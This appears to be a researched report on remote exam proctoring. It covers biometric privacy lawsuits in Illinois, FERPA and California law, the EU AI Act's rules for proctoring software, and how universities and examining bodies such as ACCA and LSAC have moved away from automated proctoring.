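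The student Charles Hines dropped his suit against Proctorio after the company let his expert examine its source code. Proctorio's *Stipulation of Dismissal* (2022) records both sides' agreement that the software detected faces but did not recognise them, measure facial landmarks or track eye movements. The stipulation is better evidence than a statement on the company's website, because Hines had sued to prove the opposite and his expert had seen the code. But it is an agreement between the parties, not a finding by a judge. It also predates Continuity Check, Proctorio's newer face-comparison option, so it does not show how the Illinois law applies to that feature.

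#### How universities became financial institutions

The Illinois law exempts financial institutions that are subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. Several universities argued that they were financial institutions because they lend money to students.

DePaul University in Chicago won on this argument in November 2022. Cody Powell, a student, had sued over its use of Respondus Monitor and argued in response that DePaul's business was education. In *Powell v. DePaul University* (2022), Judge Robert Gettleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explained that the federal rules cover any institution "significantly engaged" in financial activities, even if they are not its main business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had said in 2000 that universities could qualify through their lending.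 DePaul took part in federal student aid and lent directly to students, so Gettleman dismissed the case.

Courts had already accepted the same defence from Bradley, Northwestern and Elmhurst universities. Lewis University and the Illinois Institute of Technology failed at first because they had not yet shown that they did enough lending. The university has to prove this, as Goodwin's *Banking on an Exemption* (2023) explains.

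The judges had a reasonable basis for reading the exemption this way, since federal agencies had treated universities as financial institutions for years. The result is still odd, because whether a university needs a student's written consent to collect a face scan depends on its involvement in student loans, which have nothing to do with the scan.

#### Why new suits would be harder

In 2024, Illinois greatly reduced the damages companies risk under the law by amending it so that each person can recover only once, instead of for every scan. Phillip Bridges, one of the students who sued Respondus, reported using its software more than 20 times. At $1,000 per negligent violation, he could once have claimed $20,000 for 20 violations, but the limit would now be $1,000. In April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied this limit to cases already pending,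 according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

The same court ruled for Samsung in a case about a photo app that made face templates on people's phones. It held that a company does not possess or collect biometric data just by supplying software that processes it on the user's device, as Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) explains. Respondus and Proctorio say that their face measurements stay on the student's computer and disappear after the exam, so they could now make a similar argument. A judge might still distinguish an app that sorts someone's own photographs from one that checks a student on a university's behalf and reports the result.

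In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit also exempted a company that supplied voice identification to a financial firm (Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026)). Lopez and Hasan note that another appeals court had reached a similar result in May by citing a banking rule that covers identity checks for "financial and nonfinancial transactions". A proctoring company might argue that this phrase covers exam identity checks, but neither case involved exams, so it is unclear whether the argument would work.

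### What federal student privacy law covers

The main federal law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which applies to schools and universities that receive federal education money. It lets students see their education records, ask for corrections and, in many cases, prevent the university from giving them to outsiders. A proctoring video that the university or its contractor keeps about a particular student usually counts as an education record.

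FERPA does little to limit proctoring because it regulates how universities handle records, not what they may record. It also lets a university share records with a contractor without the student's consent if the contractor does work that university staff would otherwise do, stays under the university's direct control, and uses the records only for that work. A live proctor who watches without recording may create no record. FERPA generally doesn't cover bar examiners and other professional bodies because they are not schools.

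The Supreme Court decided in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that students cannot sue under FERPA either. They can complain to the Department of Education, which can ultimately withhold a university's federal funding. That penalty is too severe to be a credible threat in a dispute over one student's exam video.

FERPA also matters to the Illinois cases because, under the federal rules that Gettleman cited, a university that counts as a financial institution satisfies the financial privacy rule by complying with FERPA. DePaul students therefore lost the protection of a law that required their written consent before anyone scanned their faces, and the federal rules that apply instead do not require that consent.

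### California's law and the pressure from Washington

California passed the Student Test Taker Privacy Protection Act (SB 1172) in 2022, and it took effect in January 2023. The law allows companies that proctor exams in education to collect, keep, use and share only the personal information they need to provide the service, with exceptions such as complying with a court order.

This should stop a company from using exam videos for unrelated purposes such as advertising. Respondus has said it already excludes recordings from California from its product research, so companies can evidently treat the state's students differently. But the law applies to the companies and does not require a university to show that an exam needs proctoring. If a university orders webcam video and a room scan, the company can say it needs both to provide that service.

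At the federal level, politicians and campaigners have mostly asked questions. In December 2020, senators led by Richard Blumenthal wrote to ExamSoft, Proctorio and ProctorU about privacy and the treatment of disabled students and students of colour. ExamSoft admitted in its reply that it kept no statistics on face recognition inquiries. No federal law on proctoring followed.

That same month, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained to the attorney general of the District of Columbia about Respondus, ProctorU, Proctorio, Examity and Honorlock. It argued that the companies broke consumer protection law by collecting too much personal data and by using secret, unproven methods to judge students' behaviour. The complaint does not appear to have led to any public enforcement action.

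Examining bodies have had more success when the software fails. In July 2026, Meazure Learning, which runs ProctorU, agreed to pay the State Bar of California $5.25 million over the February 2025 bar exam and to waive $1.36 million in unpaid bills, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Calif. State Bar Settles Suit Against Exam Vendor for $5.25M* (2026). TaxProf Blog's *Law Grads Settle Class Action Related to California Bar Exam* reports that the company has also reached a preliminary settlement with test takers. Losses from a ruined exam can be calculated, whereas Calabrese wrote that he would have struggled to put a dollar value on the scan of Ogletree's bedroom even if the law had allowed damages.

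### Proctorio's lawsuits with its critics

Proctorio has also been in court over what people may say about its software. Its longest case was in Canada, against Ian Linkletter, a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia. In 2020, Linkletter criticised the software on Twitter and posted links to the company's instructional videos, which showed how the software monitored students. Proctorio sued him that September for copyright infringement and breach of confidence.

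Linkletter asked the court to dismiss the case under a 2019 British Columbia law against lawsuits that suppress public debate. The law lets a judge dismiss a suit over a statement on a matter of public interest unless the suit has substantial merit and the harm is serious enough to justify letting it continue. EFF called it "bizarre" to treat links to publicly viewable videos as copyright infringement.

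Justice Warren Milman dismissed only part of Proctorio's suit against Linkletter. He rejected claims that Linkletter had bypassed technical protections and about a screenshot of Proctorio's help site. But he let the company continue suing over seven tweets that linked to the videos, according to The Ubyssey's *Linkletter considering appeal after anti-SLAPP application against Proctorio lawsuit mostly refused*. Linkletter lost his appeal in 2023, as Canadian Lawyer's *BC Court of Appeal upholds copyright infringement claim of exam monitoring software* reports. These rulings allowed the case to go to trial but did not finally decide whether he had broken the law.

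Friesen (2025), in *Former UBC employee and exam monitoring software company settle lawsuit*, reports that the two sides settled after five years without a trial. The terms are confidential, but both said no money changed hands. Linkletter, who no longer works at UBC, said he felt he had won his life back.

Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, had a similar dispute with Proctorio, but he sued the company. Johnson had posted tweets that linked to short excerpts of Proctorio's code to support his criticism, and Proctorio had used copyright complaints to remove the tweets. The case settled about a year later. EFF, which represented Johnson, called the settlement a victory for fair use, while Proctorio's *Legal Update* describes it as Johnson withdrawing his lawsuit.

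Lawsuits like these can discourage criticism from the people best placed to find faults in the software, such as students who examine the code and staff who share the instructions. A critic may spend five years in court even if they end up paying the company nothing.

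## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act will require companies that make automated proctoring software to test it and document its weaknesses. Universities will have to train the people who review the software's flags and tell students about the software. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act does not ban automated proctoring or set a maximum error rate for it, but it has banned using AI to infer students' emotions since February 2025.

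### Why exam monitoring counts as high-risk

The Act bans a few uses of AI, leaves most alone, and puts strict duties on uses it calls high-risk. Annex III lists many of these. Its education category includes systems intended to monitor and detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests (point 3(d)).

The Act classifies exam proctoring software as high-risk because AI in education can affect a person's studies and career, and therefore their ability to earn a living. The Act's drafters also thought that badly designed systems could be especially intrusive and repeat old patterns of discrimination, for example against disabled people or people of certain ethnic origins. The classification depends on what the software is for, so a company cannot avoid it by showing that its product makes few mistakes.

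### Which products the category covers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret point 3(d) as covering remote exams and exam halls, live monitoring and later analysis, and public and private institutions at every level. One example is a system that uses facial recognition and object detection at an in-person exam. A university that returns to exam halls but installs AI cameras would therefore still have a high-risk system.

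The category covers only software that both monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour, in tests that count towards a grade or other evaluation. A plagiarism checker for homework is not covered, because students do that work unsupervised. A program that only records an exam for people to watch, as ProctorExam did in Copenhagen, would probably not be covered either, because it doesn't detect anything.

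Professional examiners are harder to classify. The draft defines educational and vocational training institutions broadly, but an accountancy body or bar examiner that sets exams without teaching could argue that it falls outside the definition.

#### Two doubtful exemptions

A system listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission gives two examples from proctoring.

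In the first, software compares a student's face or identity card with the registered candidate, and a human proctor decides what to do about a mismatch. This exemption depends on the proctor making that decision. If a startup check keeps the exam closed until the software finds or matches a face, the software has in effect decided, so the same reasoning should not exempt the check.

In the second case, a proctor already suspects a student and uses an AI system to check the suspicion. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports whether they are consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving a completed human activity.

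That is hard to reconcile with another rule in the same draft, under which a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. In the Bocconi case, the Italian data protection authority treated Respondus' automated flags as profiling. The proctor in the example also has not finished judging the student, and Duolingo's experiment with fake alerts suggests that the software's answer could easily decide that judgment.

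The Commission could still change these examples. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, it extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have been published by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators are expected to follow the Commission's reading.

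### The ban on inferring emotions

*AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists emotion recognition in schools and universities as one of nine prohibited practices. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, which do not cover detecting cheating. Testing and human review do not make a prohibited system lawful.

The ban covers more than faces. The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics as well as physical ones, according to the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Software that infers stress from a student's typing rhythm would therefore probably be banned too.

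Under the Commission's separate guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, online exam software may track where a student looks to detect unauthorised material, but it may not use the same eye movements to infer anxiety.

Software can use the same camera and measurements to score anxiety and to flag gaze, so a company can comply by removing the anxiety score and keeping the gaze flag. The ban stops software from assessing students' feelings but not from flagging behaviour those feelings cause, such as an anxious student repeatedly looking away from the screen.

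It is less clear whether the ban covers a product that is claimed to detect an intention to cheat. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes inferring intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. Such a product might escape the ban and still be high-risk under a separate entry in Annex III.

### What companies and universities will have to do

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In proctoring, the provider is usually the software company and the deployer is usually the university. The Act also covers American companies that sell to European universities. A university that builds its own software has both sets of duties.

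Suppose a company sells a face detector that works well in good light but often misses students who wear masks or sit in dim rooms.

#### The company's duties

The company must first identify the foreseeable risks to people's rights, reduce them and keep checking for new ones. These failures are foreseeable, since universities were warning instructors about masks and lighting during the pandemic. The company would have to consider students who are locked out or distracted by warnings, and instructors who wrongly treat a missing-face flag as proof of cheating. It could then retrain the detector, or let the exam open even when the software finds no face.

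The Act requires data for training and testing to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. For a detector that has to work in bedrooms, a company would need webcam video that includes masks, headscarves and poor light, not just well-lit portraits.

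It would also have to examine more than the average miss rate. Suppose that 1% of the test images show masked faces, and that the detector misses 40% of those but only 1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is about 1.4% (0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1%), even though it misses a masked student's face in two of every five images.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. The company must state the system's accuracy in its instructions to the university, along with known circumstances that reduce it and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. This could be the most useful duty, because companies now publish so little about their systems' errors, but students may never see the instructions.

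The system must also automatically keep logs of what it does. A log of when the detector lost each face would show whether most of these failures involved the same few students.

Finally, the company must design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the rule, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. This detector's report could show the video frame beside each missing-face flag and note that masks and dim light often cause such flags.

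Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not change much by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the Act's uneven division of responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. A company can put a warning on the screen, but the university decides whether instructors have time to review the recordings. Changing what counts as evidence, as Duolingo did, is a more concrete step than telling reviewers to be careful.

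A company will generally be able to assess its own exam-monitoring software and declare that it complies, without an outside check before the product goes on sale. The European Parliament and Council note in the amendment that, among the uses in Annex III, assessment by an outside body currently applies only to biometric systems.

#### The university's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official online text of that article of the Act, sets out the university's main duties. The university must follow the company's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions warn that the detector misses masked faces, reviewers must know this and have the power to dismiss the resulting flags. A university whose instructors leave most flagged sessions unwatched would struggle to show that it oversees the software.

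The university must make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. It controls conditions in its own testing rooms, though not the lighting in a student's home. If it requires masks in those rooms, it should not use a detector that cannot handle them.

The university must also monitor how the software performs. If it has reason to think that the detector puts students' rights at risk, it must tell the company and the national regulator and stop using the detector. It must immediately report serious incidents, which under the Act include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a detector repeatedly locked out Black students, that could count as a serious incident.

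Universities must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. They do not have to keep the video that long. A university could delete recordings within weeks, as the IT University of Copenhagen did, and still keep a record of when the detector failed.

Universities must tell students that they are subject to a high-risk system. The Act does not give students a right to refuse the system or take another exam instead, so the notice is little help to a masked student unless it also explains how to have the face checks turned off. If a decision based on the system's output seriously harms a student, the student can ask the university to explain the AI's role in it.

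Public universities, and private bodies that provide public services, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who could be affected, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. For remote proctoring, the assessment should cover students who cannot safely remove a mask or have no well-lit room, and say what happens if they cannot start the exam. It can build on the impact assessment that data protection law already requires, which regulators found inadequate at several universities.

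### When the duties begin

| Date | What applies to exam monitoring |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the high-risk duties, now postponed |
| 2 December 2027 | New start of the high-risk duties |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The last row matters because most products are already on sale. If a company sold a model in the EU before 2 December 2027, the duties will not apply to that model until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling it to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which would help students at public universities if those universities count as public authorities. A private university with an older product might have no deadline.

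This gives companies a reason to keep a poor face detector, since replacing it may bring the product under the full set of duties, which they can otherwise avoid for years. Many will probably need to change their products anyway, because browsers, operating systems and methods of cheating keep changing. But the Act does not make clear how large an update must be to count as significant.

### Was the delay justified?

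The European Parliament and Council gave practical reasons for the changes: the technical standards were late, several countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and compliance was costing more than expected. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that MEPs approved the changes in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

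Regulators presume that a company complies with the Act if it follows the standards. Without a standard, a company has to guess what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for a face detector, and a wrong guess may be expensive for a small company. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

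But the delay means students will take exams for another 16 months without the new protections. Companies have had the text of the Act since July 2024 and have heard complaints about face detection since 2020. They can also check, without a European standard, whether a detector misses people in masks or dim rooms. NIST tested algorithms on masked faces within months of the pandemic's start.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism of the amendment. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment gives the EU more time without fixing this.

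The delay is much easier to justify for the formal assessments that depend on standards than for the duty to tell universities how often a detector fails. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for that duty. The new date is at least fixed, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

### A new legal ground for testing bias

Checking whether software treats groups of students differently requires knowing which students belong to which group. That often means using data about race, religion or health, which European data protection law restricts. The Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a special ground for using such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extended this ground to deployers, including universities, and to other AI systems.

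A European university could now have a legal ground to compare flags by race or skin tone, as the Louisville study did, or to check whether the software flags disabled students more often. It may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary, and must first establish that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. It must also replace names with codes, restrict access, record its reasons for using the data and delete the data afterwards.

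No other party may access the sensitive data. This protects students, but it could make independent checks harder, because a university may be unable to give the data to an outside research team. The university could still publish the results.

The new ground is also only a permission, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment does not require anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so from December 2027 under the Act's data rules, but a university can choose not to.

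The amended Act should make it easier for equality bodies to get evidence. They can ask the national regulator for a system's documentation when they need it for their work, and the regulator can demand it from the company or the university. In Robin Pocornie's case, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights could not check Proctorio's unpublished study. Under the amended Act, a body in that position could ask to see the company's test results.

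## What have universities and examining bodies changed?

Several universities stopped using automated proctoring in 2021, though some replaced it with people watching over Zoom. Others turned off the face checks, let students take the exam elsewhere or changed the exam itself. Since late 2025, organised cheating and capable AI assistants have led major examining bodies to return to test centres. This spares most candidates from false flags and cameras in their bedrooms, but some have to travel a long way. Hardly any institution has published results showing whether its change worked.

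### Ending automated proctoring

The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign started using Proctorio in spring 2020 under an emergency contract. In January 2021, it told staff that it would not renew the contract past the summer. According to Inside Higher Ed, its memo cited "significant accessibility concerns" and worries about privacy, data security and equity. Kevin Pitts, a vice provost, said the university was letting an emergency licence run out rather than "cutting ties". It still used ProctorU for some fully online degrees. In a notice that July, the University of Illinois (2021) referred instructors to a workshop on alternatives such as proctoring over Zoom.

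In *AI proctoring tools discontinued after spring 2021* (April 13, 2021), the provost's office at the University of Oregon ended the use of any tool that relied mainly on "AI surveillance", after weighing the need for effective exams against students' privacy. It also discouraged proctoring over Zoom. It promised more seats in the campus exam centre for fully online courses, and stipends for staff who wanted to move away from high-stakes exams.

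At the University of British Columbia (UBC), where Ian Linkletter had criticised Proctorio, the academic senates restricted automated proctoring. UBC's *Message to the community regarding Senate vote on use of remote proctoring* (2021) reports that the Vancouver senate voted on March 17 to stop the use of tools that record students automatically and analyse the data with algorithms. The Okanagan senate did the same on March 25. Both bans took effect immediately, late in the term, so the university offered instructors extra teaching assistants. UBC's *Proctorio instructor guide* still lists both restrictions.

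Both senates made an exception for exams where an outside accreditor requires the software. Similarly, the *Guiding Principles for Online Proctoring* at Mohawk College in Ontario allows remote proctoring where an accrediting or regulating body requires supervised exams, and in courses designed to be taught online. Because of these exceptions, the limits on proctoring don't protect many students on professional courses, who may have the most to lose from a false accusation.

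Some restrictions were temporary. In February 2021, York University in Toronto restricted online proctoring to exceptional circumstances for the duration of the pandemic. The student newspaper Excalibur called this a win for students who had complained about discrimination, inequity and privacy. The period covered by the restriction ended when the university declared the pandemic disruption over in *Disruption Resulting from the COVID-19 Pandemic to end 25 November 2022* (2022).

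Universities that ban automated analysis may still require students to be on camera. UBC's *Update on Proctorio & Alternate Exam Technologies* recommended combining LockDown Browser with a Zoom call. This prevents false flags from a face detector, and a live call does not have to be recorded. But students who share a bedroom still have to show it to someone, and human proctors have biases too.

### Keeping the software with fewer checks

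At the University of Denver, Iturbe-LaGrave and Gentile-Mathew encourage instructors to use many features of LockDown Browser and Respondus Monitor, but advise them to turn facial detection off. They expect its false flags to fall disproportionately on students of colour, students with certain accommodation needs and students with unstable connections. They also mention students who move in order to concentrate.

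Turning off face detection could greatly narrow the gap in flags between students with darker and lighter skin. At Louisville, about 81% of that gap came from "missing from frame" flags, which might disappear without face detection. The instructor would no longer get an automatic warning when a student leaves the room, but could still see this in the recording.

Denver's approach protects privacy much less, because the webcam still records the student and the room. It is also only advice, so a student's treatment may depend on whether the instructor has read it. The two specialists qualified their advice with "at this time", and Respondus has since replaced its vision software. Denver would need new tests to know whether the setting still makes a difference.

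Toronto's Seneca Polytechnic keeps Respondus Monitor but discourages its use. Its *Important Respondus Notice* endorses the software "for limited purposes only", such as when an accredited programme requires a proctored exam or the type of assessment calls for it. The notice warns that covered or badly framed faces and poor video can cause errors. Under the notice, instructors should notify their department head, tell students about the software at the start of the course, and plan an alternative in case of technical trouble or for students who need certain accommodations.

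Seneca also asks instructors to run a practice test a few weeks before the real one and discuss the results with students. If the software cannot detect a student's face or does not work with their screen reader, the student then has time to arrange an alternative. Seneca generally requires students' eyes and ears to be visible, but it allows religious, cultural and medical head coverings.

But Seneca Polytechnic still requires a room scan. It says students have 65 seconds to show the desk, the area under and behind it, the space around the chair and the front of the monitor, plus any paper or calculator. Anyone without a separate webcam needs a mirror or a phone to show the monitor. Students can ask for more time. They should also sit at a solid surface, not on a bed, and make sure as far as they can that they are alone. These rules are difficult for a student whose only private space is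 a bed, or who is looking after a small child.

Seneca Polytechnic tells instructors in *Academic Integrity* that the software will miss some suspicious behaviour, so they need to watch the videos in full. For a two-hour exam with 40 students, that means 80 hours of video. The advice is sound, but few instructors will follow it, given how rarely ProctorU's customers reviewed even the flagged sessions.

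Seneca has run out of licences for Respondus Monitor. It tells instructors to remove the software from a test if some students have not yet registered, or to make a separate version for those students if the test has already begun. In the second case, the college will film only some of the class, for reasons unrelated to students' needs or the risk of cheating. If it can accept the unmonitored results, it is hard to see why it had to film the other students.

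### Letting students take the exam another way

Conestoga College, also in Ontario, gives students a right to refuse the software. According to its *Respondus Monitor Opt-Out*, a student who opts out must tell the instructor, who then chooses either another assignment or a test on campus, taken on a monitored college computer with a human proctor. The college warns that its test centre has limited space, so the time may be inconvenient.

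This is a real alternative for a student who lives nearby and has free afternoons. It is less useful to a parent who can study only after the children are in bed, or to someone who lives three hours away, unless the instructor chooses the assignment, which the student cannot insist on.

The engineering faculty at the University of Ottawa adopted a stronger opt-out rule during the pandemic. The university's *COVID exam guidelines* let professors use Respondus, although the faculty's executive did not support it. Professors who used it had to offer a "fair and effective" alternative to anyone who opted out, for any reason, and announce this right in the syllabus. Students therefore knew about the choice early and did not have to disclose a disability or describe their home to get the alternative.

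Neither institution reports how many students opted out. Those figures would be useful, particularly alongside those students' marks. If the alternative is much harder or easier than the proctored exam, the choice is unfair to one group.

### Changing the assessment

A university can also avoid proctoring by setting work that students can do unsupervised. Seneca's suggestions include take-home exams, projects, group work and peer review. In summer 2020, about 1,500 professors at Illinois attended teaching academies that covered such alternatives.

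One of the university's engineering professors, Ahmed Elbanna, set take-home, open-book exams and then graded each one with the student in a 15- to 20-minute meeting. Elbanna told Inside Higher Ed that the meetings showed how students were thinking and whether they had done the work themselves. They also let students find and correct their mistakes. A student who lives far away can meet by video, without a room scan or a detector.

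The main drawback of oral exams is the staff time they take. A class of 200 would need between 50 and 67 hours of meetings for a single exam. An oral exam can also disadvantage students who stammer or are very anxious, so it needs accommodations too. Elbanna's favourable account describes one teacher's experience and has no comparison group.

### The Indian law admissions test

An instructor can replace an exam with a conversation, but that isn't practical for an admissions test that has to rank thousands of applicants. India's national law universities rank applicants with a shared exam, the Common Law Admission Test (CLAT), which candidates take at test centres. In 2020, the pandemic delayed CLAT several times, finally to September 28. On September 3, the National Law School of India University in Bengaluru announced that it would hold its own test on September 12 to avoid losing the academic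 year. Candidates would take it at home, with AI and human proctors monitoring them.

The Supreme Court let the test go ahead but barred the university from releasing results until it ruled. On September 21, the court cancelled the admission notice and ordered the university to admit students through CLAT. The judgment in *Rakesh Kumar Agarwalla v. National Law School of India University* (Bhushan, 2020) gives two reasons that concern remote proctoring.

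The first was the integrity of the exam. On August 25, the university's vice-chancellor, Sudhir Krishnaswamy, had told another court that a home test for about 78,000 students would be "completely compromised". He was speaking for the group of universities that runs CLAT. Nine days later, the university announced a home test, and Bhushan saw no reason for the change of mind.

The second reason was access. Candidates needed a steady connection of at least 1 megabit per second and a Windows computer, since the software did not run on Macs, phones or tablets. About 69,000 people had registered for the undergraduate CLAT, and the university said it was the first choice of more than 60% of CLAT applicants. Bhushan therefore expected around 41,400 applicants, but only 24,603 applied and 23,225 took the test. The judges held that the short notice and technical requirements had violated many students'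 constitutional right to equality.

The shortfall of almost 17,000 applicants suggests that something kept people away. But it doesn't show how many lacked a computer and how many missed a deadline that fell only days after the announcement. Nor does it show how many were, as the court inferred, poor or from marginalised groups.

The ruling also rested on a separate ground, that the university had agreed to use CLAT when it joined the group, so it is not a general ban on exams at home. The judges declined to decide whether cheating had spoiled the test, although the university had acknowledged that some candidates copied questions after logging in and shared them through messaging apps and email.

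### What AI assistants have changed

Capable AI assistants have made remote exams harder to protect. A student who once needed a knowledgeable friend to cheat can now get answers from a phone outside the camera's view. Seneca warns its instructors that LockDown Browser cannot control a second device.

AI has also weakened the take-home exam, the main alternative to proctoring. An August 13 committee report (MIT, 2026) found that AI can produce credible answers to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs, coding, and problems in mathematics and science. A take-home exam looked like a good substitute for Proctorio in 2021, but it may now show little about what a student can do alone.

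The committee urges instructors to consider oral exams, portfolios that students build over a semester, and outside assignments combined with a conversation in class. Elbanna's method fits this advice because the meeting is now more useful than the take-home paper. The committee accepts that such methods need more teaching assistants and class time, and asks whether MIT should limit class sizes.

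MIT instructors had also asked for lockdown browsers. The committee recommends studying them but says the current ones are buggy and error-prone and feel like surveillance. For now, it prefers supervised in-person exams in most cases. It also warns against relying too heavily on such exams, because short exams leave little time for careful thought and give students less reason to work on long, difficult problems.

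The committee is just as cautious about software that claims to detect AI-written text. It warns that even a low rate of false alarms can seriously harm individual students, and that the software may mistake the writing of non-native English speakers or neurodivergent students for AI output. MIT's discipline committee does not accept a detector's result as sufficient evidence. A university could apply the same rule to proctoring flags.

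MIT's advice suits a university whose students live on or near campus. A distance-learning university can copy the conversations and portfolios MIT recommends, but would need to rent exam halls. Other American universities have become stricter. Constantin (2026) reports in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* that Princeton dropped an honour code more than a century old and Chicago's law school banned phones and laptops in first-year classes.

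### Back to test centres

#### ACCA

ACCA, the accountancy body, has more than 500,000 students. It stopped selling most remote bookings for its on-demand exams on November 4, 2025, according to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. Its scheduled exams moved to centres in March 2026. ACCA's stated reason is the security of remote exams "as technology evolves". Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said more directly that the sophistication of cheating was "outpacing" the available safeguards, according to The Hans India's *ACCA Ends Online Exams Over AI Cheating Concerns*.

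The main exception is for students in countries where ACCA has no exam centre. Its Professional Diploma in Sustainability also stays remote everywhere. Students who had already bought remote bookings for on-demand exams could use them until they expired.

Sources disagree about whether disabled students can take exams remotely. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, lists medical needs among the grounds for a remote exam. ACCA's own page does not list them, and it responds to a question about remote exams for students with additional support needs by offering accommodations at its centres. A student who cannot leave home therefore cannot be sure that ACCA will allow a remote exam.

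ACCA's exception also depends on the student's country, not the length of the journey to a centre. A student in a country without a centre can take the exam at home, but the British student with a 280-mile round trip cannot.

#### The LSAT

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) announced in February 2026 that nearly everyone would have to take the LSAT in person from August. Its main reason was also security, but the immediate problem was organised cheating rather more than AI assistants. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the decision to services in mainland China that helped people cheat on the remote test. LSAC had already suspended online testing there after October 2025, and it has no test centres there, so honest candidates have to travel abroad.

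The council has published some evidence for its decision. Krinsky, in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, reports that remote candidates made up about 40% of all test takers but most of those whose scores LSAC held back for investigation. A remote candidate was therefore at least about 1.5 times as likely to have a score held as someone at a centre. A hold does not prove cheating, and LSAC may have found more to question in remote sessions. But holds also delay honest candidates' applications, so the higher rate among remote candidates is a reason to prefer centres even if many of the holds were mistaken.

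Remote candidates also made up most of the few who could not finish the test because of a problem. Krinsky nevertheless writes that test centres are not a "panacea". In The Daily Texan's *National law school admissions test removes remote option* (2026), one student said that people had used fake identity cards to take the LSAT for others. Candidates can also get AI glasses into a test centre.

LSAC's *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions* lists four groups who may test remotely:

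- people whose disability accommodations require it
- American military personnel stationed abroad, and family members stationed with them
- candidates in the United States, its territories or Canada who are more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with space
- candidates in those places whose centre closes unexpectedly, if LSAC cannot readily move them to another.

In February, LSAC promised exceptions for "extreme hardship" in reaching a centre, which could have covered poverty or caring for a relative. The final list of exceptions covers only distance and closures. A candidate who lives 170 miles away but can drive there in under three hours may still not qualify. LSAC also refuses exceptions for a preferred day or time, even though a carer may be free only on certain days.

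Candidates without a car may have another problem. The three hours are driving time in the list but "travel time" in Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. Someone who lives two hours away by car and five by bus would qualify based on travel time but not driving time.

LSAC has tried to reduce the burden by adding test centres and appointments. It aims to offer significantly more places at each test than it had candidates at the same test a year earlier. Everyone who still tests remotely will have a live human proctor and stricter security, so disabled candidates who need to test at home will be among the most closely watched.

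### Who gains and who loses

No institution appears to have measured how its change affected different groups of students, so the table gives the effects expected from the rules described above.

| Change | Students far away | Disabled students | Students with caring duties | Students with little money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live video call instead of automated proctoring | Can still stay at home | No automated flags, but a proctor may misread movements | Can stay at home, but relatives may interrupt | Still need a webcam, good connection and quiet room |
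| Face detection turned off | Can still stay at home | Fewer flags for moving out of view | Little change | Fewer flags caused by poor light or cheap cameras |
| Campus exam on request | Little help without a centre nearby | Helps if the room suits them | May get an inconvenient time | No equipment needed, but travel costs money |
| Project plus conversation | Can talk by video | Flexible, but speaking may be hard | Easier to schedule | No need for hours of quiet on one day |
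| Test centre for nearly everyone | May have long journeys | Depend on the centre's accommodations | Must arrange care | No equipment needed, but may pay for travel and a hotel |

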